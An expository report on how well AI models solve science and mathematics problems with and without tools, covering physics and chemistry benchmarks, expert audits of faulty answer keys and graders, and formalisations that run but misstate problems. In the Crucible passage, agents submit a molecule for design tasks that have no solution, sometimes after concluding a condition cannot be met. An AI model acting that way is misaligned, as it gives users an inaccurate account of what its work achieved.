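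The definitions behind the statement also have to be right. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. This is good evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong one would probably have caused problems in that proof.

Lean users on Lean Zulip (2025), the community's discussion forum, had recommended that anyone attacking an open problem put its statement in a short separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Software can then check that a new proof proves that statement. Volunteers made such a file for the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Anthropic ran the same kind of comparison for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement about whole numbers is simple enough for most readers to check themselves.

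Alpöge's release also proves a more general result about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Mathlib supplied the statement for the zeta function, but the release has its own lines for the L-functions, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks them clause by clause. Two of those lines require the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0. If they also allowed 0, some zeros of the L-functions would make the statements false. The strict condition is correct, but confirming that took a person who knows where those zeros lie.

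## Do specialist tools help with physics and chemistry?

Specialist tools help a great deal when a task calls for the operation they perform, such as predicting the product of a reaction or the decay rate of a particle. They help much less with general questions. In a 2024 study, chemistry tools lowered the exam scores of leading models in most comparisons. The best evidence for physics is from October 2026, when four coding agents attempted a particle physics calculation with and without specialist tools. All 20 attempts with the tools came within a factor of 1.5 of the reference result, compared with 6 of 20 without them. The comparison favours the tools somewhat, because they share their origins with the reference calculation.

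### Decisions that come before the calculation

A contest problem in number theory usually contains everything needed to solve it, but in physics or chemistry someone has to decide which laws apply to the situation described, which effects are small enough to ignore, and which units and conventions to use. A solver cannot check these decisions because they are part of formalisation.

One example is the width of an unstable particle, a measure of how quickly it decays. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, ask for the width of a heavy particle of mass M that decays into two lighter particles of mass m. The strength of the interaction is y. For the simplest type of interaction, the formula is

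width = (y² · M / 8π) · (1 − 4m²/M²)^(3/2)

With y = 0.87, M = 1,240 GeV and m = 320 GeV, the width is 23.46 GeV. For a closely related interaction, the exponent is 1/2 instead of 3/2, and the width is about 32.0 GeV. Python evaluates either formula accurately, but the calculation doesn't show which one the problem requires.

Chemistry software leaves similar decisions to its users. Quantum chemistry programs calculate a molecule's energy from the behaviour of its electrons, but the user has to state how many electrons are unpaired. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crucible* that a calculation with the wrong number can still finish and return a plausible energy. In one of their tests, the model Nemotron-3.5-Lightning calculated the energy barrier of a reaction involving a negatively charged ion, but chose a description of the electrons without the spread-out functions such ions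 need. All six calculations finished normally, and the model reported a wrong barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol.

Mistakes of this kind are common in physics. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 wrong answers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to olympiad-level problems without tools. In 31% the model misunderstood the physical situation, in 25% it misapplied a physical law, and in 8% it misread the geometry or a diagram. Algebra errors accounted for 18%, incomplete derivations for 13% and purely numerical errors for 6%. In one case, the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall, so it missed one of the problem's two solutions.

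Opus 4.6 solved 28.1% of the full set, so algebra and numerical errors together lowered its score by about 17 points. A code interpreter raised its score by a similar amount, 15.0 points, on 400 of the problems. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Python can fix most execution errors while leaving the larger group of set-up errors. The best of the 18 models without tools, Grok 4.2, scored 33.7%. Trained students scored 48.5%, although that figure uses the best answer from two or three students on each problem.

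Training can improve how a model sets up a problem. In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a problem about a cable and a cylinder in which a model confused the cylinder's diameter with its radius, so it used the wrong lever arm and overestimated the cylinder's acceleration. They trained small models to write out the objects, forces and constraints before starting the mathematics. On the benchmark PhysReason, the smallest Qwen model scored 22.9% after this training, compared with 17.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored about the same either way (53.3% and 54.0%), so the benefit may be limited to weak models.

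### Chemistry tools in 2024

Early chemistry agents were tested on very few tasks. ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, was evaluated on 14, and Coscientist, which could also control laboratory equipment, on six. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison. Their agent used tool-integrated reasoning with 29 tools, including a Python interpreter, a search of the PubChem database and programs that predict reactions.

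The agent was tested on specialised tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and on general exam questions. The table shows four of the 14 specialised tasks, with 50 questions each, followed by three sets of exam questions.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a molecule from its written structure | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
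| Predict a drug's side effects | 44% | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Work back from a product to its ingredients | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| MMLU-Chemistry (school and college, 70 questions) | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| SciBench-Chemistry (college calculations, 223 questions) | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| GPQA-Chemistry (graduate level, 93 questions) | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

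Tools raised every score on the specialised tasks, by up to 70 points. On the exam questions, they lowered five of the six scores. The exception was Claude on SciBench, which consists of calculations. The losses on MMLU and GPQA are only five to seven questions per set, so any one of them could be due to chance, but together they make it unlikely that the tools helped.

Yu and colleagues had a chemistry expert and two doctoral students classify the GPT-4o agent's mistakes. Of 102 errors on the specialised tasks, over 99% came from the tools. Of 64 errors on MMLU-Chemistry, over 90% were reasoning errors, such as applying a wrong fact, overlooking information in the question, or choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis.

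Several of the chemistry tools, including the reaction predictor, are neural networks, so unlike a calculator they can return a wrong answer to a correctly posed question. With the tools, GPT-4o and Claude got almost identical scores on all four specialised tasks, even where they differed by 10 or 18 points without them. Scores with the tools seem to have depended mainly on the accuracy of the tool, since the language model only had to pick the right one and pass on its answer.

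The reason tools lowered scores on the exam questions is less clear. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question, and that a wrong output can override knowledge the model already had, but they did not test either explanation. The pattern resembles both later results in which merely offering Python to reasoning models lowered their contest scores and the fall in physics scores on ReasonZoo.

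### Chemistry tools in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested 14 newer models on Crucible Bench, a set of 1,078 tasks that cover the design, synthesis, simulation and analysis of chemicals. The models could use 75 chemistry tools as well as Python. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with tools and 0.239 with all tool calls disabled. Every model scored higher with tools, by 0.15 to 0.33.

These gains include the effect of Python and file handling, because the comparison without tools removed those too. Some of the gain also comes from how the tasks are scored. In 50 tasks, the agent looks for the best reaction conditions by running simulated experiments that return real measured yields, and it scores zero if it reports conditions it has not tested. Another 20 tasks grade the files that a simulation produces. A model without tools can earn little or nothing on these 70 tasks, but they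 account for at most 2.6 of GLM-5.3's 30.6 points.

Scores ranged from 0.129 to 0.242 without tools and from 0.302 to 0.545 with them. A model's score without tools did not reliably predict how well it would use them. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a Google model with downloadable weights, scored lowest without tools but beat GPT-oss-120b when both had them. Liu and colleagues did not test Claude, Gemini or any of OpenAI's closed models, so it is unknown how much the strongest systems would gain.

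Even with tools, performance varied widely between tasks. These are GLM-5.3's results on six of the twelve kinds:

| Task | What counts as correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculate how strongly a molecule binds to water, or its acidity | Within 1.0 kcal/mol, or 1.0 unit of acidity | 0.800 |
| Turn a written procedure into a laboratory protocol | Partial credit for each detail | 0.702 |
| Calculate the energy of a molecule's shape or of a reaction | Within 1.0 kcal/mol | 0.629 |
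| Design a molecule that meets given conditions | Every condition met | 0.607 |
| Plan a synthesis | The patented route among up to ten proposals | 0.200 |
| Predict the yield of a reaction | Within 10 percentage points | 0.180 |

The low score for synthesis planning is partly due to strict scoring, which gives no credit for a workable route that differs from the patent. The yield predictions were poor, and no model did better than a method that gives the same number for every reaction. In one case, GLM-5.3's reasoning raised the possibility that an additive might disable the palladium catalyst but dismissed it as speculative. The model predicted a yield of 80%, compared with a measured yield of 0.5%.

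Some agents also had the right information but did not use it. After a tool reported that its preferred structure had the wrong molecular formula, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still ranked that structure first, ahead of a candidate with the correct formula. Seven of the design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to say so. Across the 14 models, agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that one of the conditions was impossible to meet.

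Knowledge of chemistry could even hurt performance. In the search for good reaction conditions, three of the highest-ranked models started with two popular modern ligands (molecules that bind to the catalyst) and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, an older ligand that gave the highest average yield in most of the tasks. Ling-3.0-Flash ranked twelfth overall but did best on this search. The stronger models would have discovered their mistake if they had tested more widely.

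Training a model to use its tools may matter as much as the model's strength. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to use chemistry tools, which scored 91.8% across six kinds of task. It beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also had tools but not this training. The comparison does not include the same models without tools, so it shows the benefit of specialised training but not how much the tools helped.

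### Research problems in physics

In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked more than 50 physicists to write problems based on their own research, whereas most physics benchmarks use problems from courses or contests. The resulting benchmark, CritPt, has 71 challenges, each roughly at the level of a warm-up project for a new graduate student, and also breaks them into 190 smaller questions called checkpoints. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. The problems are unpublished, and the answers are long numbers, formulas or Python functions that are hard to guess. One challenge is public as an example, and the other 70 form the test.

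The public example concerns a quantum computer that stores two qubits (units of quantum information) in four qubits to make some errors detectable. A circuit prepares the starting state with five operations, each with a total probability p of suffering one of 15 possible errors. The task is to find, as a function of p, how faithfully the circuit prepares the state when the user discards every run with a detected error.

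Each of the five operations can go right or fail in 15 ways, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations. A program can go through all of them, while a model working in words has to find a shortcut. GPT-5 failed all five attempts without tools and succeeded in four out of five with Python. When it also had web search, it succeeded only twice. An easier checkpoint has two operations and the answer (1 − 12p/15)², which GPT-5 found every time without tools.

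On the 70 test challenges, Python nearly doubled GPT-5's score but left about nine in ten attempts wrong.

| GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting | Average score, challenges | Challenges solved in at least 4 of 5 attempts | Average score, checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 5.7% | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| With Python | 10.6% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| With Python and web search | 12.6% | 10.0% | 21.4% |

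The middle column corresponds to three, six and seven challenges, so these differences rest on very few problems. No other model scored above 2.0%, but Zhu and colleagues gave tools only to GPT-5. They also tested giving the model the correct answer to each checkpoint before it attempted the next. Without tools, this raised GPT-5's checkpoint score from 15.3% to 20.0%, the same score it reached with Python. Having correct intermediate results therefore seems to help about as much as being able to run code.

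An expert who read GPT-5's responses to the public example found its use of tools odd. The model ran code where a short derivation would have been simpler, and it searched the web at length before judging whether the results were relevant. The scores reported here are CritPt's original ones, and the next section covers the later corrections. CritPt tested only general tools, so its results do not show what a program built for physics would add.

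### Searching for a particle with and without physics tools

HEPTABench, a framework built by Menzo and colleagues, lets researchers change one part of an agent, such as the model, the software around it, the instructions or the tools, while keeping the others fixed. Its main test compares coding agents that have only their usual tools with the same agents given a set of particle physics tools as well.

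The task concerns a hypothetical particle that interacts only with muons, heavy relatives of the electron. Other particles, produced by collisions in an accelerator, would occasionally emit the hypothetical particle as they decay. It would then fly through shielding and might decay inside a detector region 112 to 163 metres away. The agent has to work out, for a range of masses, how strongly the particle must interact for the detector to record at least three decays.

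If g is the strength of the interaction, the expected number of recorded decays is

N(g) = N_int · g² · B · Σⱼ wⱼ · Pⱼ(g) · Aⱼ

Here N_int is the number of collisions, B is the share of decays that the search looks for, and j runs over simulated particles. The weight wⱼ measures how often such a particle appears, and Aⱼ is 1 if its decay products would hit the detector and 0 if they would miss. Pⱼ is the probability that the particle decays inside the detector region. If the particle enters that region after a distance L_in and leaves it after L_out, then

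Pⱼ(g) = exp(−L_in/λⱼ) − exp(−L_out/λⱼ)

where λⱼ is the average distance it travels, which is proportional to 1/g². For small g, nearly all the particles fly straight past the detector, and P grows in proportion to g². Together with the g² for production, this makes N proportional to g⁴. For large g, almost all of them decay before they arrive. The detector can therefore find the particle only if g lies between a lower and an upper boundary.

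Menzo and colleagues specified the interaction, the detector and the simulation program, Pythia, so that the task has a definite answer. They left the agent to decide which particles can emit the new one and how often, how to configure and combine the simulations, and how to trace each particle to the detector. The physics tools do much of this work. One calculates the production rates, another runs Pythia, and others select the relevant particles and follow them to the detector. The tools come with written guidance on configuring Pythia.

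Menzo and colleagues tested Claude Code running Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and Codex running GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. Each of these four systems made five attempts with the physics tools and five without them.

| Measure | General tools only | With physics tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts with the number of decays and both boundaries typically within a factor of 1.5 of the reference | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
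| Attempts with an overall score of at least 0.9 out of 1 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Typical error in the number of decays, by system | Factor of 1.3 to 8.9 | Factor of 1.02 to 1.05 |

With the physics tools, every system scored higher on average, and more consistently. The agents also wrote 1.8 to 4.4 times less analysis code. In one pair of attempts, Opus 4.8 wrote 1,020 lines without the tools, and with them it made 40 successful calls to five physics operations.

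The tools did not improve every part of the answer. For a particle with a mass of 0.06 GeV, the correct lower boundary was 8.62 millionths. GPT-5.6's median answer over five attempts was 10.7 millionths with the physics tools and 10.3 without. All five of its answers with the tools were between 10.6 and 10.7 millionths, about 24% too high, and GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same wrong value. The models probably made the same choice each time about something the tools had left open. When Menzo and colleagues scored only the two boundaries, GPT-5.6 scored slightly lower with the physics tools (0.808) than without them (0.836).

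### Whose method do the tools contain?

The tools have choices of method built in, so they supply part of the solution as well as doing calculations. For example, a common approximation for the production rate fails near the minimum energy needed to produce the particle, and the full calculation is necessary. An agent with only Python has to know this, while the physics tool does the full calculation automatically.

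This help is legitimate, since physicists use such software for the same reason, but it complicates the scoring. Menzo and colleagues acknowledge that the tools and the reference calculation share a lineage. An agent that uses the tools will tend to agree with the reference, even where both contain the same mistake, while an agent that makes a different but defensible choice could lose marks. Menzo and colleagues checked parts of the reference independently, including one production formula against measured decay rates, but a reference from a separate group with its own software would be a better test.

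The instructions also differed. In preliminary runs, the GPT models in Codex never called the physics tools. Menzo and colleagues then added a short note to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software gives the model. The note told the model that the tools were available and to prefer them where they applied, but it didn't name any tool or explain any physics. The Claude models used the tools without such a note. For the two GPT systems, the gain therefore comes from the tools and the note together, and a user who installed only the tools might have seen no gain.

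Each system also had only five attempts per condition. The difference across all four systems, 6 of 20 against 20 of 20, is too large to be chance. For a single system, though, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of little more than half.

### A tool for decay rates

The second HEPTABench test is simpler, with eight tasks about particles that decay into two others, like the width calculation above. The agent has to give the numerical widths and, for seven tasks, the formulas. Menzo and colleagues compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with and without two specialist tools that calculate decay and collision rates. GPT-5.5 did the same tasks with general tools only. Each configuration had ten attempts per task.

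| Result | Haiku 4.5, general tools | Haiku 4.5, with physics tools | GPT-5.5, general tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully correct attempts | 6 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Widths within 1% of the reference | 32 of 170 | 156 of 168 | All |
| Correct formulas | 26 of 150 | 130 of 148 | All |

Haiku could already run Python in the first condition, so its failures there did not come from arithmetic alone. In 122 cases, both the formula and the number were wrong, which suggests that the model made mistakes in deriving the formula. The specialist tool does the derivation, but Haiku still has to state which particles are involved, their masses and spins, and how they interact. This formalisation step probably explains some of the remaining failures. On one kind of decay, Haiku completed only four of ten attempts even with the tools.

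This comparison has a similar flaw to the particle search, because the condition with physics tools also included instructions to use them. That condition also ran on a slightly newer version of Claude Code, but neither difference is likely to explain the increase from 6 correct attempts to 63.

Specialist tools could not improve GPT-5.5's score on these eight tasks because it was already perfect. A tool may still be worth having if a small model with it costs less than a large model without it, but Menzo and colleagues did not compare the costs. The physics tools also do not support a type of interaction found in two of the benchmark's original tasks, which Menzo and colleagues left out of the comparison. On such problems, an agent has to derive the answer itself, which GPT-5.5 did reliably and Haiku did not.

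## How much of the remaining gap in science is an error in the tests?

Errors in the tests account for much of the gap on leading science benchmarks, and for most of it on some. In a 2026 audit of six physics benchmarks, experts blamed the model for only 19 of the 308 errors they recorded. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys and graders that rejected correct answers. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 32.3% on CritPt before the audit and 87.5% after it, though not on the same questions or with the same tools. The audit did not test any model both with and without tools, so it does not show how much tools help.

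### Sorting the errors

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues recruited faculty and graduate researchers, nearly all from Yale, to review questions in their own subfields. The reviewers sorted the errors into three classes. In a model error, the question and the answer key are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the grading software marks its answer wrong. In a benchmark error, the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the key is wrong.

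| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench (school to olympiad level) | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt (research problems) | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 30 | unknown | 2 |
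| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The total mixes two kinds of count. For the first four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed in a preliminary run, and they attributed 12 of those failures to the model. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they reviewed every question in the chosen set, whether or not the model had failed it, and had no original marks to check for grader errors.

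The labels involve judgment. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. The reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have made them more lenient towards the model. But only 22 of the disagreements involved the model-error label. Even if the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 22, it would have been responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures.

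### A rejected answer and an incomplete question

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres and a fourth identical ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key has √6·P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but PHYBench's rule-based grader gave GPT-5.6-Sol's answer no credit.

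Rule-based graders on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics produced 88 of the 95 grader errors. UGPhysics, which combines the algebra system SymPy with a language model as a second judge, had only three. Grading has the same translation problem as solving, because software has to turn a written answer into something it can compare.

Challenge 44 in the CritPt benchmark contained an error. The task was to find the lowest energy of a small magnetic system, the Kitaev honeycomb model, to three decimal places, but the question didn't give the formula for the energy. Some physicists describe each spin with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. The energy depends on products of two of these, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. The auditors fixed the question by adding the formula.

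Some answer keys contain plain mistakes. A question in HLE-Physics about the apparent angles between stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, yet the key gives −√2. GPT-5.6-Sol's answer, 2 − √2, is correct.

### How much the scores rose, and why

The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score per attempt. The last column converts the scores into the average number of questions it got right.

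| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Questions right, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5, then 91.3 |
| PHYBench | 100, then 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5, then 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, then 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0, then 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, then 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0, then 75.5 |
| CritPt | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6, then 47.3 |
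| CMT-Benchmark | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5, then 42.8 |

The model's score on HLE-Physics rose after the audit, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly, because the auditors removed 86 flawed questions that it had failed in the preliminary run. They did not check the questions it had passed, so any flawed ones among those stayed in. If they had repaired the 86 questions instead, its score on all 202 could have been from 45% to 88%, depending on how many of them it solved. Ansari and colleagues say that the model often had the right solution where the answer key was wrong, so the true figure is probably well above 45%.

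CritPt needs a different explanation. The 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* leaderboard. The company runs all 70 challenges without an agent harness, so the models have no tools, and a server run by the benchmark's creators marks the answers. Ansari and colleagues had the expertise to audit only 56 of the challenges. They repaired 19 and dropped two, leaving 54. The official solutions are not public, so they derived their own.

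The repairs account for little of the increase, since GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges under the auditors' grading before any repair. The choice of challenges doesn't explain it either. Even if all of the model's correct answers in the original run had been among those 56, it would have scored only about 40% on them. The difference of more than 40 points must come mostly from the answer key, the grader and the use of tools, since GPT-5.6-Sol had tools only in the auditors' run. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in that run, yet its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, so the key and the grader probably matter most.

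Other corrections of CritPt point the same way. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements, and the model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. CritPt has since been revised as CritPt v2. The best score on the original in late November was only 35.7%. When v2 came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so each scored at least 43%. However, v2 also gives models a tool for running code, which may explain some of the difference.

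Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its overall index of model intelligence. This makes the test harder, but any remaining faulty problems are probably among those 40, because a model rarely matches a wrong answer key five times in a row.

### Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode

According to Epoch AI, Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, and its designers deliberately made it too hard for the models of the time. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50% and left the rest open to interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the way the designers selected questions.

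When test designers keep only the questions that models fail, they can raise the share of faulty questions, because a wrong answer key makes a question look hard. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 70% of the other 90. The designers then keep all 10 faulty questions and 27 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 27%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, verifying 668 questions as they stood, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. Seven models gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer changed, and 8 to 12 points on the full set. These figures imply that about a quarter of the scored questions had changes that could affect the mark. Physics was among the hardest subjects to check.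 Of the physics questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged only 30% of the problem statements valid and left most of the others as uncertain.

In the SciCode benchmark, models write numerical code for research problems that are split into steps, and a problem counts as solved only if every step passes its tests. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 263 defects in the benchmark, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions. Of the 64 problems they kept, 58 had at least one defect of this kind.

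Some tests rejected correct programs. One required agreement to within one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic allows. Another checked a method that splits a matrix into two factors, and it accepted only one choice of sign, although the opposite choice is equally valid. Hu and colleagues estimate that finding 150 of the 192 defects took specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics.

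Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the same 64 problems before and after the corrections, with the same software. The models solved between 9% and 27% of the problems before the corrections and between 69% and 92% after. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth. They reviewed all the corrections themselves, so an outside check would make the result stronger.

Mathematics tests have errors too. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in its research-level set. Scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

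### What a faulty test does to the tool gain

Suppose a share f of the questions have a key or grader that rejects every correct answer. If a model solves a share a of the sound questions alone and a share b with a solver, then

measured tool gain = (1 − f) · (b − a)

If 40% of a test's questions are flawed and always marked wrong, a solver that raises a model's accuracy on the sound questions from 60% to 90% raises its overall score from 36% to 54%. The gain looks like 18 points when it is 30 on the sound questions. The share of mistakes removed is even more misleading, because the solver removes 75% of the model's mistakes on the sound questions but appears to remove only 28% on the whole test. No solver could lift the overall score above 60%.

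Errors in the tests may have affected the gain of about five points that Python gave GPT-5 on the original CritPt. Ansari and colleagues did not retest GPT-5, so the corrected gain is unknown. Errors also matter for Humanity's Last Exam, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to the consulting firm SVA. Those 4.1 points may be a larger share of the attainable improvement than a maximum score of 100% would suggest.

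In this formula, a faulty test shrinks the gain from tools but cannot make it negative, so it would not explain why Python lowered physics scores on ReasonZoo. A strict grader could explain the drop if using a solver changes the form of the answer. In the rope problem, Python might return 0.136P instead of a formula with a square root, and a rule-based grader might reject it. Nobody has tested whether this happened on ReasonZoo.

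The physics audit does not show how much tools help. No model had tools on PHYBench, PRISM-Physics or UGPhysics. On the other three benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol used tools through Codex and Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. After correction, Gemini trailed GPT-5.6-Sol by 0.3 to 7 points on the first three benchmarks and by 9 to 33 points on the other three. Tools may have widened the lead, but the other three benchmarks are also harder, and the models differ in ability. Newer tests do not answer the question either, because Artificial Analysis runs CritPt v2 only with a code tool and HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, only without tools.

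### What the models still get wrong

Ansari and colleagues also examined the 45 questions on the corrected benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. They describe three common kinds of mistake but do not count how often each occurs.

- **Answering a related question.** A problem about vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations in quantum theory, asked for the sum of the diagrams' symmetry factors. The model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals.
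- **Overlooking an allowed case.** The model accepted a claim that a system of electrons is superconducting. The question allowed the case in which electrons cannot move between sites, where superconductivity is impossible.
- **Using a valid result where it doesn't apply.** For a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments land. The fragments can land at different times, so the rule does not give their landing positions without a further assumption.

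GPT-5.6-Sol had tools for all three of these questions, but none of the mistakes was one of execution.

Models show a similar weakness on SciCode when they have to supply more of the science themselves. The corrected scores above come from tests that include an expert's background explanation. Without it, the share of problems solved fell from 90.6% to 65.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 87.5% to 51.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One problem specified an unusual form of an equation, but all three models that Hu and colleagues examined in detail used the textbook version instead.

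High scores on questions with known answers also don't mean that a model can do original research. Ansari and colleagues tried several open problems in theoretical physics with GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems. The result is hard to compare with the successes in mathematics because Ansari and colleagues don't list the problems or say how much computation they used. One possible reason for the difference is that agents can test a proof with a proof checker, but no program can confirm that a new physical theory describes the world.

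## What still goes wrong when a solver is attached?

Attaching a solver removes many calculation errors but adds mistakes that a model working alone can't make. The most common is a formalisation that runs but misstates the problem. In an October 2026 study, 82% of the wrong formalisations that two Anthropic models wrote still ran, so the solver gave no warning. A model may also replace an argument with a search, abandon a correct answer after reading a tool's output, or call tools needlessly and neglect useful ones. Changes to the software around the model have reduced most of these failures, and have helped more consistently than stronger models have.

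### Formalisations that run but misstate the problem

In the ticket problem, the equation that left out the booking fee ran without an error. To count such cases in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write formalisations for Z3 (logic), MiniZinc (constraint problems) and PDDL (planning from a starting state to a goal).

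| Kind of problem | Formalisations | Wrong | Wrong but ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 5,020 | 1,088 | 957 (88%) |
| Constraints | 346 | 220 | 86 (39%) |
| Planning | 600 | 187 | 187 (100%) |
| All | 5,966 | 1,495 | 1,230 (82%) |

Of the 5,701 formalisations that ran, about one in five was wrong. The planning row overstates how many errors the models made, because 116 of its 187 errors come from faulty questions. A bug in the benchmark had replaced each robot's position with the robot's name and reversed the directions between tiles. Without those questions, 81% of all errors still come from formalisations that ran.

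Other errors probably went uncounted, because the logic and constraint tests checked only the answer. *ORGEval* (2025) gives an example in which a model of car production contains a constraint that should not be there. The constraint makes no difference with the example's figures, so the solver still returns the correct optimum of 40 SUVs for $2,000, but it could return a wrong one with other figures.

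*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains why no program can fully check the translation of a problem into a formula. A formula is sound if it allows only the answers the user intends, and complete if it allows all of them. Only the user knows what they intend, so software has nothing to compare the formula with. Suppose the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, counting from 0. A formula that allows both 1 and −1 is complete but unsound, and a solver using it may return −1, which is wrong.

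Proof checkers catch only some of these errors. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) reaches its maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. One omits the requirement that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false, so it can't be proved. Another replaces "there is a point x such that for every y" with "for every y there is a point x". That version is trivially true, since x can be y itself, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

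### How the formal language affects mistranslation

The language a model writes in affects how often its answers are wrong. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* measures this on 4,577 instances of 100 constraint problems and verifies the answers with a separate program. The models either wrote their own search in Python or wrote a specification, in Python or MiniZinc, for Google's optimisation library OR-Tools. The table shows the share of returned answers that were correct.

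| Model | Own search in Python | OR-Tools through Python | OR-Tools through MiniZinc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 83.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% | 89.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

MiniZinc's type checks reject some faulty models before they run, which makes its answers the most trustworthy, but it also returns fewer answers. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 52.2% of all instances through MiniZinc and 70.2% through the Python interface to the same solver. The Python interface is the better choice unless the user can't check the answers, in which case MiniZinc is safer.

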